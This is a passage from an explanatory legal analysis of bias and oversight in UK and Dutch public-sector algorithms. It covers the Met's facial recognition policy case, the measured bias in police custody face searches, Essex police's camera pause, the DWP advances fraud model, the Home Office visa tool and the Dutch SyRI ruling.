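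The Met then asked for time to review its policy, and replaced it in September 2024. Thompson dropped the complaint about his own stop under a settlement that included a payment to him, so no judge ruled on it. The claimants amended their case to challenge the new policy. Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with narrowing the watchlists, but Holgate and Farbey noted that the Met had decided on a review in March, two months before the claim began.

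The claimants accepted that the Met could lawfully use facial recognition and publish a policy on it. They argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much freedom over where to put the cameras, the argument that had succeeded in South Wales. The test was whether the policy gave officers a discretion so broad that in practice its use depended on their will and not on the law.

| | South Wales documents in *Bridges* | Met policy of September 2024 |
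|---|---|---|
| Who can be on a watchlist | Included "other persons where intelligence is required" | Listed categories, such as people wanted by the courts, suspects in serious crimes and, at some deployments, missing people |
| Where the cameras can go | No criteria | Hotspots for crime or missing people, and nearby access routes; certain events and critical infrastructure; places where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be |
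| Who decides | Usually the officer commanding the event | An authorising officer, on a written application, who must refuse if the use would be disproportionate |
| Size of a watchlist | 400 to 800 people | 13,419 to 19,199 people in the policy's first eight months |

A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for that police district. The Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons and scores each one. Officers may also rely on "operational experience", which the claimants called too subjective. The judges read this as the Met's collective knowledge of policing London, not one officer's hunch. They found that the rules on purpose, people and places worked together, and that the required proportionality check was a real constraint because the policy gave officers practical guidance on it.

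The claimants' expert, the mathematician Martin Utley, estimated that the policy allowed cameras in 85% of London, and later in 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The Met calculated that hotspots covered 25% of the city, and that the parts of them where it could physically place cameras covered 7.6%. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. They saw no inherent link between how much ground a policy covers and whether it is lawful, since a rule's clarity doesn't depend on the size of the area it covers.

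A police force with good lawyers can easily meet the requirement of a legal basis. The requirement works much like a process duty, because the police comply by writing down and publishing clear criteria, however generous. The Met's policy is far clearer than the South Wales documents, and its watchlists are at least about 20 times as long. Big Brother Watch puts the number of faces scanned in London in 2025 at 4.2 million.

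The rules still have some value to the public. Unlike in South Wales, where no such rule existed, an officer who put cameras somewhere outside the permitted categories would now be breaking a published policy, and a claimant could take that to court.

### Questions the London claimants did not raise

The claimants did not argue that facial recognition was unnecessary or disproportionate. The judges therefore considered whether the policy told officers to weigh proportionality, but not whether any deployment was proportionate.

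The judges also excluded evidence about how officers used the system. Carlo described seeing police stop people who had covered their faces near the cameras. The Met's records showed watchlists of the same size at different places, and the judges agreed that officers might have used the same list twice, although the policy ties the list to the deployment. But they could not reach a conclusion on this because the claim concerned the policy's wording. A claimant who challenged particular deployments could ask a court to examine such evidence, though the result would apply more narrowly.

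Discrimination received the least attention. The claimants brought no case under the equality duty, and the judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted". Writing on the media law blog Inforrm, the legal academic William Page calls this a missed opportunity. A claim about biased software would have had to overcome the 2023 test, which nobody in the case disputed. The choice of locations might have been a better target. Even error-free software will scan more Black people if the police use it mostly in Black neighbourhoods, and a laboratory cannot test for that.

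The judges left room for such a case by accepting that a policy could lack the quality of law that Article 8 requires if it had the effect of discriminating against part of the community. A future claimant would need evidence on where the cameras go and who lives or walks there. That evidence is easier to collect than the information missing in *Bridges*, because the Met publishes its deployments and the census records where people live.

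Thompson has said that he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal after the ruling. The Met also argued that, even if the claim succeeded, section 31(2A) barred any remedy because a clearer policy would have changed nothing for the claimants. The judges did not consider this argument because they dismissed the claim.

They also declined to speculate about permanent cameras, although the Met had already installed some in Croydon, south London. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), an item in a daily news digest, reported in October that the force would install more on Oxford Street in December to check Christmas shoppers against a watchlist.

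## Measured bias in police face matching, 2024 to 2026

South Wales Police lost *Bridges* because it had never checked its software for bias. In September 2024, police chiefs had to decide how to respond after a laboratory had found bias in the software that every force uses to search custody photographs.

### Searches of the Police National Database

Police forces across the United Kingdom use the Police National Database to share intelligence. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings describes how they also use it to identify people from pictures. A trained operator runs a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, against about 19 million custody images, which are police photographs of people they detained. Cognitec's software returns the most similar faces. The operator compares them by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer,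 who is supposed to find other evidence before acting. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

When police compare a face from CCTV with a database after the event, they call it retrospective facial recognition. A mistaken match directly harms the person in the database who looks similar, rather than the person in the CCTV picture.

### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test using photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody images, split equally by ethnicity (Asian, Black and white) and by sex. In 3,513 searches the database held a picture of the volunteer, and with no threshold set, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of these.

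In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any face the software returned was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one face above the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found, when in the database | False positive rate: white volunteers | Asian volunteers | Black volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
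| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate for white people is so low that it probably reflects a single false match, so the exact ratio between the groups is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be chance. As the threshold falls, the ratio shrinks but the gap in percentage points grows, so lawyers for either side could use the same table to support their case.

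At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it also missed some people it should have found. It identified 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones.

Error rates in real use are probably different from those in the test. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike, and it contains a different mix of people. The test photographs were also mostly of good quality, unlike much CCTV footage.

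### The setting in use and the human check

The Home Office and the police have refused to say what threshold they use. The Home Office says that at the "operational setting" the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's table, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. If so, the false positive rate for Black volunteers at that setting was about 5.5% or higher. The Home Office described this as bias "in a limited set of circumstances".

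The main reassurance is that people check every result. The software makes no decisions, and officers must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. In late 2025 the police reissued their training and guidance to remind operators of this. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine the searches. The inspectors were to look at whether the bias had affected people, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

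Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' November 2026 finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little checking before acting, and in a small number of cases officers "relied too heavily" on a match. Operators had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

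These findings weaken the reassurance but do not show how many people the bias harmed. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, thought this was "more by luck than design". People whom officers question and release may never learn that a face search identified them.

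### A threshold raised and lowered again

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, through which chief constables coordinate, ordered a higher match threshold. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

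At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The figures don't separate right matches from wrong ones. Some of the 10,500 lost results must have been errors the higher threshold was meant to remove, and others may have been real offenders in poor pictures. In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 in 100 correct matches, but a blurred picture can score low even when the match is right.

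Few people outside the police and the Home Office knew about the bias. Ministers learned of it in October 2024, and the National Physical Laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, but the Home Office did not publish the report until December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) learned of the bias only the week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given how regularly her office dealt with the Home Office and the police.

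### Whether the reversal breached the equality duty

The council's record meets much of what *Bracking* requires. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" on race, age and gender, so it knew about the inequality. It weighed this against "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Under *Hurley and Moore*, the council could decide how much weight to give the inequality, unless its choice was irrational.

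Pete Fussey, an academic who once reviewed the Met's facial recognition trials, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. He may be right under human rights law or section 19, where a judge decides whether the reasons are good enough, but his point probably fails as an argument about due regard.

A challenger would do better to ask who made the decision and what they knew. Each chief constable has an equality duty and cannot delegate it. If a chief constable followed the national setting without seeing the laboratory's findings, that force probably breached the duty, even if the council had studied the findings carefully.

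The council knew how many leads forces had lost but, on the published evidence, not how many of those leads were any good. *Bridges* requires reasonable steps to fill gaps like this. Somebody could have checked a sample of the lost results by hand, a small burden compared with the harm of sending police to the wrong person. A judge would also want to know whether the council had considered a threshold between the two.

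The human check would carry more weight here than it did in *Bridges*, where the force offered it in place of an inquiry into bias. A council that had investigated the bias could treat the check as a reason to accept some of it. But the duty continues, and after the inspectors' findings the police can no longer assume that the check works.

Winning a judicial review would not necessarily change the threshold. If a judge quashed the October 2024 decision, the council could make it again with better papers, as the government did with the Independent Living Fund. Claimants also normally have at most three months to start a judicial review, and the public learned of the reversal after about fourteen months. Claimants would probably have to challenge a later decision, such as the council's approval of the equality assessments it updated in 2025.

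### Where section 19 would go further

A claim under section 19 would challenge the practice of searching at the lower threshold. Claimants often struggle to get figures for each group, but the laboratory has published them. It sorted errors by the ethnicity of the person searched for, not the person wrongly returned, though it found that most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture. It also estimated who would be wrongly returned if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be 27% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, compared with about 7% of people arrested. White men, about 69% of those arrested, would be 29%. The real database has a different mix of people, so a claimant would need the police's own records to show the size of the disparity today.

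The claimant must also show that the practice harmed him, which may be the hardest part. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch says that police do not log their use of these searches, so people can become suspects without knowing why. Some do find out, such as a man whose case reporters described in early 2026. Police arrested him over a burglary 100 miles away, in a place he had never been to, after retrospective software confused him with another person of south Asian heritage.

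The police would then have to justify the practice. Catching offenders is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about proportionality. The record that helps the council under section 149 would weaken its case here, because it shows that the police used a less discriminatory setting for a month and then gave it up. To defend the lower threshold, they would need evidence that it catches offenders whom the higher one misses, and a count of possible matches does not provide that.

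The delay in replacing the biased software makes the police's position worse. By December 2025 the Home Office had bought a replacement from Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reported that the new software had accurate settings at which results did not vary significantly between groups. Forces can adopt it only from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

On these facts, a section 19 claim looks stronger than one under section 149. It could also lead to compensation, though a court must consider other remedies first if the discrimination was unintended. The claim would still help only someone who discovered that a search had picked them out.

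### Essex: better evidence and a pause

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with more evidence about bias than South Wales had when it started. The force's *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments, lists two American tests from 2022, which the supplier provided when the force was choosing its software. In one, by the standards institute NIST, false match rates ranged from 5 in 10,000 for white women to 11 in 10,000 for Black women. In the other, the software, made by Corsight, identified over 99% of people of every skin tone. The force tried the software on its own officers in July 2024 and set the match threshold at 55 out of 100.

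The force then paid for a street test in which University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past its camera vans in Chelmsford in February 2025. The National Physical Laboratory tested the same company's software separately.

| | Cambridge field study | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Live cameras in Chelmsford | Footage and watchlists from five deployments in London and south Wales in 2022 |
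| People on the watchlist correctly identified | About half | 89%, with 18,000 names on the list |
| Differences in correct identification | Black people identified more often than white people, by about 10 in 100; men more often than women | Black men most often and white men least, but not statistically significant |
| Wrong identifications | Six people, four of them Black | About 1 in 5,700 people, with no significant difference between groups |

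Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told reporters that an offender who passed the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if Black. Wilding and Booth report his account and the force's reply in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Unlike in the custody searches, the people affected by this disparity are on the watchlist. A judge might hesitate to call being caught a disadvantage for a wanted person, but if white offenders pass undetected more often, the police are enforcing the law unevenly.

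The Cambridge finding on mistakes is more troubling and less certain. A quarter of the actors were Black. If the software were equally likely to misidentify any actor, four or more of the six people it misidentified would be Black about one time in 27. The researchers called the result unlikely to be due to chance alone, but Jennings's summary reports no disparity in incorrect identification. His summary covers the setting of 55, so one explanation is that some of the six errors occurred at lower settings.

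Essex Police had also paused deployments on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. It changed the minimum picture size and other settings. Because of the Cambridge results, it kept the cameras off while Corsight worked on the algorithm and academics gave further advice. The ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirmed that the force had paused deployments over accuracy and bias before the regulator's audit. In March 2026 the force said it was confident it could resume them.

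The force did roughly what the judges in *Bridges* hoped for. It commissioned independent testing for bias and stopped using the software when the results were bad. Its reasons for restarting are less convincing. Jennings records the supplier's assurance that it has reduced the disparity, and says that Cambridge, after the laboratory's test, judged the software fair at 55. Under *Bridges* the supplier's assurance is not enough, so the force's case depends on whether the independent work covers the altered software. The earlier tests are a weaker guide to how the altered software performs, even if the change improved it.

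### How two sound tests can disagree

Both Essex tests found Black men or Black people easier to identify, so their results are less contradictory than they look. The software missed more people in one test than in the other, which affects how large a gap a test will show.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the software scores Black people a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of spread) higher on average than white people. This figure is invented for illustration. In a street test where half the white people on the list score above the threshold, about 60% of Black people would. On footage where 89% of white people do, about 93% of Black people would. The same advantage produces a gap of ten percentage points in one test and four in the other. If people from each group passed the camera 300 times in each test, only the ten-point gap would be statistically significant.

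Conditions can affect identification rates as much as race does. In the laboratory's own footage, the software identified 93% of people at Piccadilly Circus one day and 84% at Oxford Circus on another. Essex should therefore give more weight to the Cambridge study when predicting how its own cameras will perform, and to the laboratory's results when comparing products, because every supplier's software can be tested on the same footage.

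### The law planned in November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government announced new rules for police use of facial recognition, after a consultation that closed in February. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes compulsory testing for bias, a statutory code and a new watchdog, and its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the framework will extend to other public bodies.

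| Proposal | Form of duty |
|---|---|
| Rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race | Process duty, unless the law also says what result is acceptable |
| Use only where officers believe wanted people could be present | Process duty, since officers must form a belief beforehand, whether or not anyone wanted turns up |
| Proportionate use | Close to an outcome standard if judges decide what is proportionate; a process duty if officers need only consider it |
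| Statutory code of practice | Either; a maximum gap between groups would be an outcome standard |
| Watchdog that can seek an injunction to stop a force using the technology, in extreme cases | Enforcement, which could support either form |

Compulsory testing would have made little difference to the custody searches, because the Home Office had already commissioned an independent test. The police learned of the bias from that test, tried a fix and abandoned it. An outcome standard might have stopped them, as might a watchdog that knew about the bias and was willing to go to court.

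That rule would be difficult to write. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if any difference between groups is not statistically significant, among other criteria. A code that used only this standard would encourage small tests, because they are less likely to detect a real difference. It would be better to set a maximum gap between groups and a minimum test size. Police could still meet the limit at one threshold and work at another, so the code would also have to cover the threshold in daily use.

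William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked which safeguards will be in the Act and which only in the code, how the law will measure proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework, had not reached Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

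## The UK benefits department's fraud model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a fraud model that scores requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. The department tests the model itself and decides how much of the result to publish, whereas an outside laboratory measured the bias in the police's custody searches. Campaigners have prepared legal challenges to the department's fraud algorithms since 2021, but no court has ruled on this model.

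### Who acts on the score

New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the amount they expect to receive. DWP once required a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported that DWP suspected about 100,000 fraudulent requests, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP brought in new controls, which have included the model since 2021.

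DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. The model calculates the probability that a new request is fraudulent and sends the riskiest ones to an employee, who approves or declines them. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, this employee does not see the score or know that the model made the referral. Staff also receive some requests that the model rated low-risk, so they cannot assume that every request they review is suspected of fraud.

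A person makes every decision to refuse a request, and the model mostly selects which requests a person examines. Claimants not flagged by any fraud control typically get their money the same day.

### The 2024 assessment

DWP's first fairness analysis to become public dates from February 2024 and was obtained by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information law. Officials had analysed age, disability, marital status and nationality, and found statistically significant disparities in both referrals and outcomes for all four. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that redactions hid which age groups and nationalities fared worse, and whether disabled people did. Officials had not analysed race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. They had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" on those grounds because the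 same safeguards covered everybody.

The police made much the same argument about human checks in *Bridges*, and lost.

### The 2025 assessment and its figures

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fuller analysis published in July 2025, covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred their requests and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that the employee went on to refuse the advance. A ratio of 1 means that a group had the same rate as the largest group, and DWP called a gap "notable" if the ratio fell below 0.80 or rose above 1.25.

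| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 (not statistically significant) |
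| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for people over 66 is striking but matters least, because they made only 0.1% of the requests and few people that age can claim Universal Credit.

DWP considered it a good sign if a group's two ratios were both above 1 or both below 1. By this reasoning, the model refers 16-to-24-year-olds more often because it finds more fraud among their requests. The department admitted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for people over 44, whom it refers more often and with less reason.

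A test that checks only the direction of a disparity is too easy to pass. The model passes for couples, although it referred them 83% as often as single people and was right about them only 24% as often. That mismatch is worse than the one for 45-to-54-year-olds, for whom the model fails the test.

The result for foreign nationals is harder to judge. Staff refused their referred requests about as often as those of UK nationals, which suggests that the model was no less accurate about them. But honest foreign claimants are still checked more often. Suppose the model refers 1% of requests from UK nationals and one referral in ten is correct for both groups (both figures are invented). Out of 10,000 requests from each group, it would refer 100 from UK nationals, 90 of them honest, and 227 from foreign nationals, about 205 of them honest.

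DWP pointed out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a group's figures may include people who only pretend to belong to it. This could explain some of the correct referrals but not the extra wrong ones, because the department's staff approved the requests of the people wrongly referred.

The second measure also depends on staff making the right decisions. If an employee wrongly refuses an honest person, DWP counts the referral as correct. If staff are quicker to refuse foreign nationals, the model will look more accurate about them than it is. Hiding the score from staff does not prevent this, since they can still see the rest of the claim.

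### The groups DWP could not test

Age was the only protected characteristic that the department measured in 2025. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer equality questions, and the department analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group responded. Too few of the claimants the model flagged had done so. Such a rule makes sense because people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer, but it left the department without results for race, sex, disability, religion or sexual orientation, or for combinations such as older women.

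Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created "algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination" while treating this as an excuse (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). "Untestable" goes too far, because measuring referral rates requires only each person's score and group. The department could find out the groups by surveying a sample of applicants and following up with those who don't reply. Under *Bridges*, a judge would ask whether such a survey was a reasonable step, and the nationality figures give DWP a reason to carry it out.

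The department also wrote that nationality "is not a protected characteristic". Section 9 of the Equality Act defines race to include nationality, and the 2024 analysis had counted it among the protected characteristics. The mistake could matter in court because one of the *Bracking* principles requires decision-makers to attend to the duty's specific terms. Officials who thought the Act didn't cover nationality may not have given due regard to that disparity, the largest outside the age groups.

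### Why DWP called the model reasonable and proportionate

DWP gave four reasons for keeping the model. It said that a person always decides, and that the disparities for couples and people who reported an illness looked consistent. It also said that honest claimants whom the model referred waited a median of one day longer, and that the model was about three times as good as a random check at finding fraud.

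The short delay is the strongest point, since a judge might well consider one day a small disadvantage. But the one-day figure is a median, so it doesn't show how long the longest waits were. It also covers only requests that staff approved, which leaves out anyone they wrongly refused.

The claim about effectiveness is weaker than it sounds. If 1 in 100 requests were fraudulent, a model three times as good as random selection would be wrong about 97 of every 100 requests it flagged. DWP did not publish the actual share of fraudulent requests. Sir Peter Schofield, its most senior official, later told MPs that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure it, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

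The same letter, from December 2025, gave the first figure for the model's direct savings. It had saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals, while DWP was paying out £0.8 billion in advances a year. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall's sister publication that this "raises questions about the proportionality of that tool". Schofield answered that the wider set of controls had indirectly prevented much more fraud, which is plausible but does not justify this particular control.

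The department compared the model with doing nothing and with demanding evidence from every applicant. Its published reasoning does not cover options in between, such as a higher threshold, though these would matter under section 19.

### What retraining does to the assessment

DWP responded to the disparities by retraining the model and analysing it again. Retraining means fitting the model to newer data so that it weighs each feature of a request differently. According to the transparency record, the department retrains the model when performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment identifies disparities. This comes close to an outcome standard that DWP has set for itself, though it has no maximum disparity and no deadline.

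Once the new version is running, the 2025 figures no longer describe the system in use. DWP's finding that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to continue also concerned the old version, and it made that finding partly because it had promised to change the system. DWP needs a new assessment to know whether the change worked.

Retraining can also carry a bias forward. The new data record staff decisions on requests that the old model mostly selected, so fraud in the groups it rarely flagged is less likely to appear. Staff also check some low-risk requests, which reduces this problem to an extent that depends on how many they check. DWP listed "socially constructed biases" in historic data as a risk in its data protection assessment of the model.

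In July 2026 the department sent the committee a letter about an "effectiveness assessment" of the model. MPs published the letter in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). There seems to be no separate fairness assessment for 2025–26 yet. An effectiveness assessment cannot replace a fairness assessment, because a model can become more effective while the gap for foreign nationals grows.

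### Critics, MPs and a watchdog

Most of what the public knows about the model came out through outside pressure. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports the Public Accounts Committee's conclusion that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". Officials promised MPs that analysts from outside the model's team would oversee checks on the model and that the annual accounts would include publishable results, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticises the 2023–24 accounts for stating a reassuring conclusion without the results.

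Big Brother Watch wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. Its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* also reports disparities in several pilot models. DWP consistently replies that people make the decisions and that publishing more would help fraudsters. The concern about fraudsters has some force for the list of features that raise a score, but much less for error rates by group, which a fraudster could hardly use.

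The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible nationality bias in the model and closed its inquiry in August 2026. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says classified information satisfied it that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. This answers a charge of direct discrimination but not of indirect discrimination, since DWP's own figures show that the model refers foreign nationals more than twice as often without using their nationality. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage, but outsiders cannot check this because the published figures group all foreign nationals together.

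### Why no court has ruled

To bring a claim under section 19, a woman whose advance came late or not at all would first need to know that the model had picked her out. The employee who handled her request could not tell her, because staff don't see the score, which keeps it from swaying them. She would then need figures for her group, which DWP did not publish until 2025, and then only as ratios. She would probably be arguing over a loan of a few hundred pounds, and she could apply again.

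An organisation can challenge the whole system by judicial review, but it has the same trouble finding out what it is challenging. In December 2024 the department refused to publish the equality impact assessment it had carried out before introducing the model, saying this would make the model less effective against fraud, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024). Its transparency record, published a year later, withholds 17 fields, including the model's design, its training data and how often the department uses it. The ratios give some indication of its use. No group can have more than 100% of its requests referred, so the ratio of 49.24 for people over 66 implies that the model referred at most about 2% of requests from those aged 35 to 44.

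In 2021 Foxglove, a group that campaigns and litigates on technology, began work with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People on a challenge to a DWP fraud algorithm that they thought targeted disabled people. They spent three years finding out how it worked. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that they dropped the challenge after learning that caseworkers did not see the risk scores and received a mix of high-risk and low-risk cases. Foxglove concluded that the algorithm did not influence the caseworker's review. That may be right, but being selected for review can itself harm people.

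The other attempt was a letter threatening judicial review, which the Public Law Project (2024) sent for the Work Rights Centre, an advice charity. It targeted both the advances model and what the charity believed were automatic suspensions of Universal Credit payments. The charity inferred the automation partly from the number of suspensions but could not confirm it, so its lawyers made the secrecy a ground of challenge. They relied on *Ames* (2018), in which the High Court held that the Legal Aid Agency had acted unlawfully by refusing to disclose an algorithm behind its fee offers. They also argued that flagging a request is itself a decision, which DWP could not lawfully leave to software. Neither argument requires proof of bias, so both suit an opaque system better than a discrimination claim does. The letter has not led to a judgment.

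Parliament has had little more success in obtaining figures. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals proved right, and the rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained no rates and said that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The following month IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review.

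### The visa tool that the Home Office withdrew

Claimants who knew more about a system made more progress in a challenge to the Home Office, though they did not get a ruling either. From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to grade visa applications green, amber or red. Staff scrutinised red applications more closely and took longer over them. The tool took account of nationality, and the Home Office kept a list of nationalities that counted against an applicant.

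The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants sought judicial review with Foxglove's help. It alleged race discrimination, because people from the listed countries got worse grades whatever their own circumstances. It also said the tool created a feedback loop, in which refusals made a nationality look riskier and so led to more refusals. In August 2020, before the hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, but did not accept the allegations. It said it would consider the use of nationality and the risk of unconscious bias, and would not use nationality in the meantime.

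The claimants won more in practice than Edward Bridges did, because the tool went out of use. But English judgments guide later cases through the judges' legal reasons, and no judge gave any here. The Equality Act, for example, lets ministers authorise some differences of treatment by nationality in immigration, and a judge might have had to decide whether that power could cover an automated grading system. That question remained open, and the Home Office was free to build another tool.

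A ruling on the visa tool would have been of limited help against DWP. That tool used nationality as an input, while the advances model apparently does not, so a claimant would have to show indirect discrimination. DWP could also end a case as the Home Office did, by replacing the model before a judge examined it.

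## Two Dutch welfare-fraud systems: SyRI and Smart Check

In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI, a fraud-scoring system whose workings the government kept secret. Three years later Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, a model that it had tested for bias and opened to outside scrutiny. The city abandoned the model without a court order because it could not show that real applicants were treated fairly.

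### How SyRI worked

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) looked for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other public bodies could form a partnership and ask the social affairs minister to compare their records. The SyRI law, in force since 2014, listed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, education and pensions. The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to think of any personal data that would not fit one of them.

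A data-handling foundation replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the records through a risk model. The model gave points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for rarer signs. One of the few examples the government gave was a person who had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registered several vehicles in a short time. If the total passed a cut-off, the foundation restored the person's name and sent the file to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided whether to issue a risk report. Investigators could then act on the report, which stayed in a register for up to two years. Nobody had to tell the person about the report, although anyone could ask.

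Officials ran five projects under the law, all in districts that they regarded as problem areas.

Five organisations sued, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the campaign group Privacy First, and a trade union federation joined them. One of the five, the National Client Participation Council, dropped out because it was a consultative body, not a legal entity that could sue. Two writers also sued in their own names, but the judges refused to hear their claims because neither could show a concrete link between their own lives and the data in SyRI. The case could still proceed without a person whom SyRI had flagged, because Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of the interests they represent.

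### Why the law failed

Dutch judges can refuse to apply an Act of Parliament that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone, such as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court in the SyRI case allowed the legislature some room for judgement but tested the law fully against Article 8, which is stricter than asking whether a reasonable government could have passed it. The state accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so the parties argued about whether the state could justify the interference.

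The judges agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, since the state put welfare fraud alone at between half a billion and one billion euros. The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, but the judges did not require the state to prove in advance that the system worked. They left open whether the rules were clear enough to count as law, the ground on which Edward Bridges would win in the Court of Appeal that August. They ruled against the law because it did not strike a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion into private life.

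The two sides disagreed about what SyRI was. The claimants described a dragnet that used deep learning to search for patterns. The state described a "simple decision tree" that compared existing records and looked for discrepancies. The judges could not tell whether the state was right, because it had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators and had given them no other information they could verify. The state said that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection if it disclosed them. The judges assumed in the state's favour that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

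Secrecy also weakened the state's other defences. The state said the inspectorate had validated the model, but the judges could not check this. It relied on analysts to remove false hits, but nobody outside knew how they chose which to remove. It had done only one data protection impact assessment, for the legislation as a whole, and did not explain why it had not done one for each of the five projects. No independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the files it linked. The judges concluded that the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

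### Who bears the cost of secrecy

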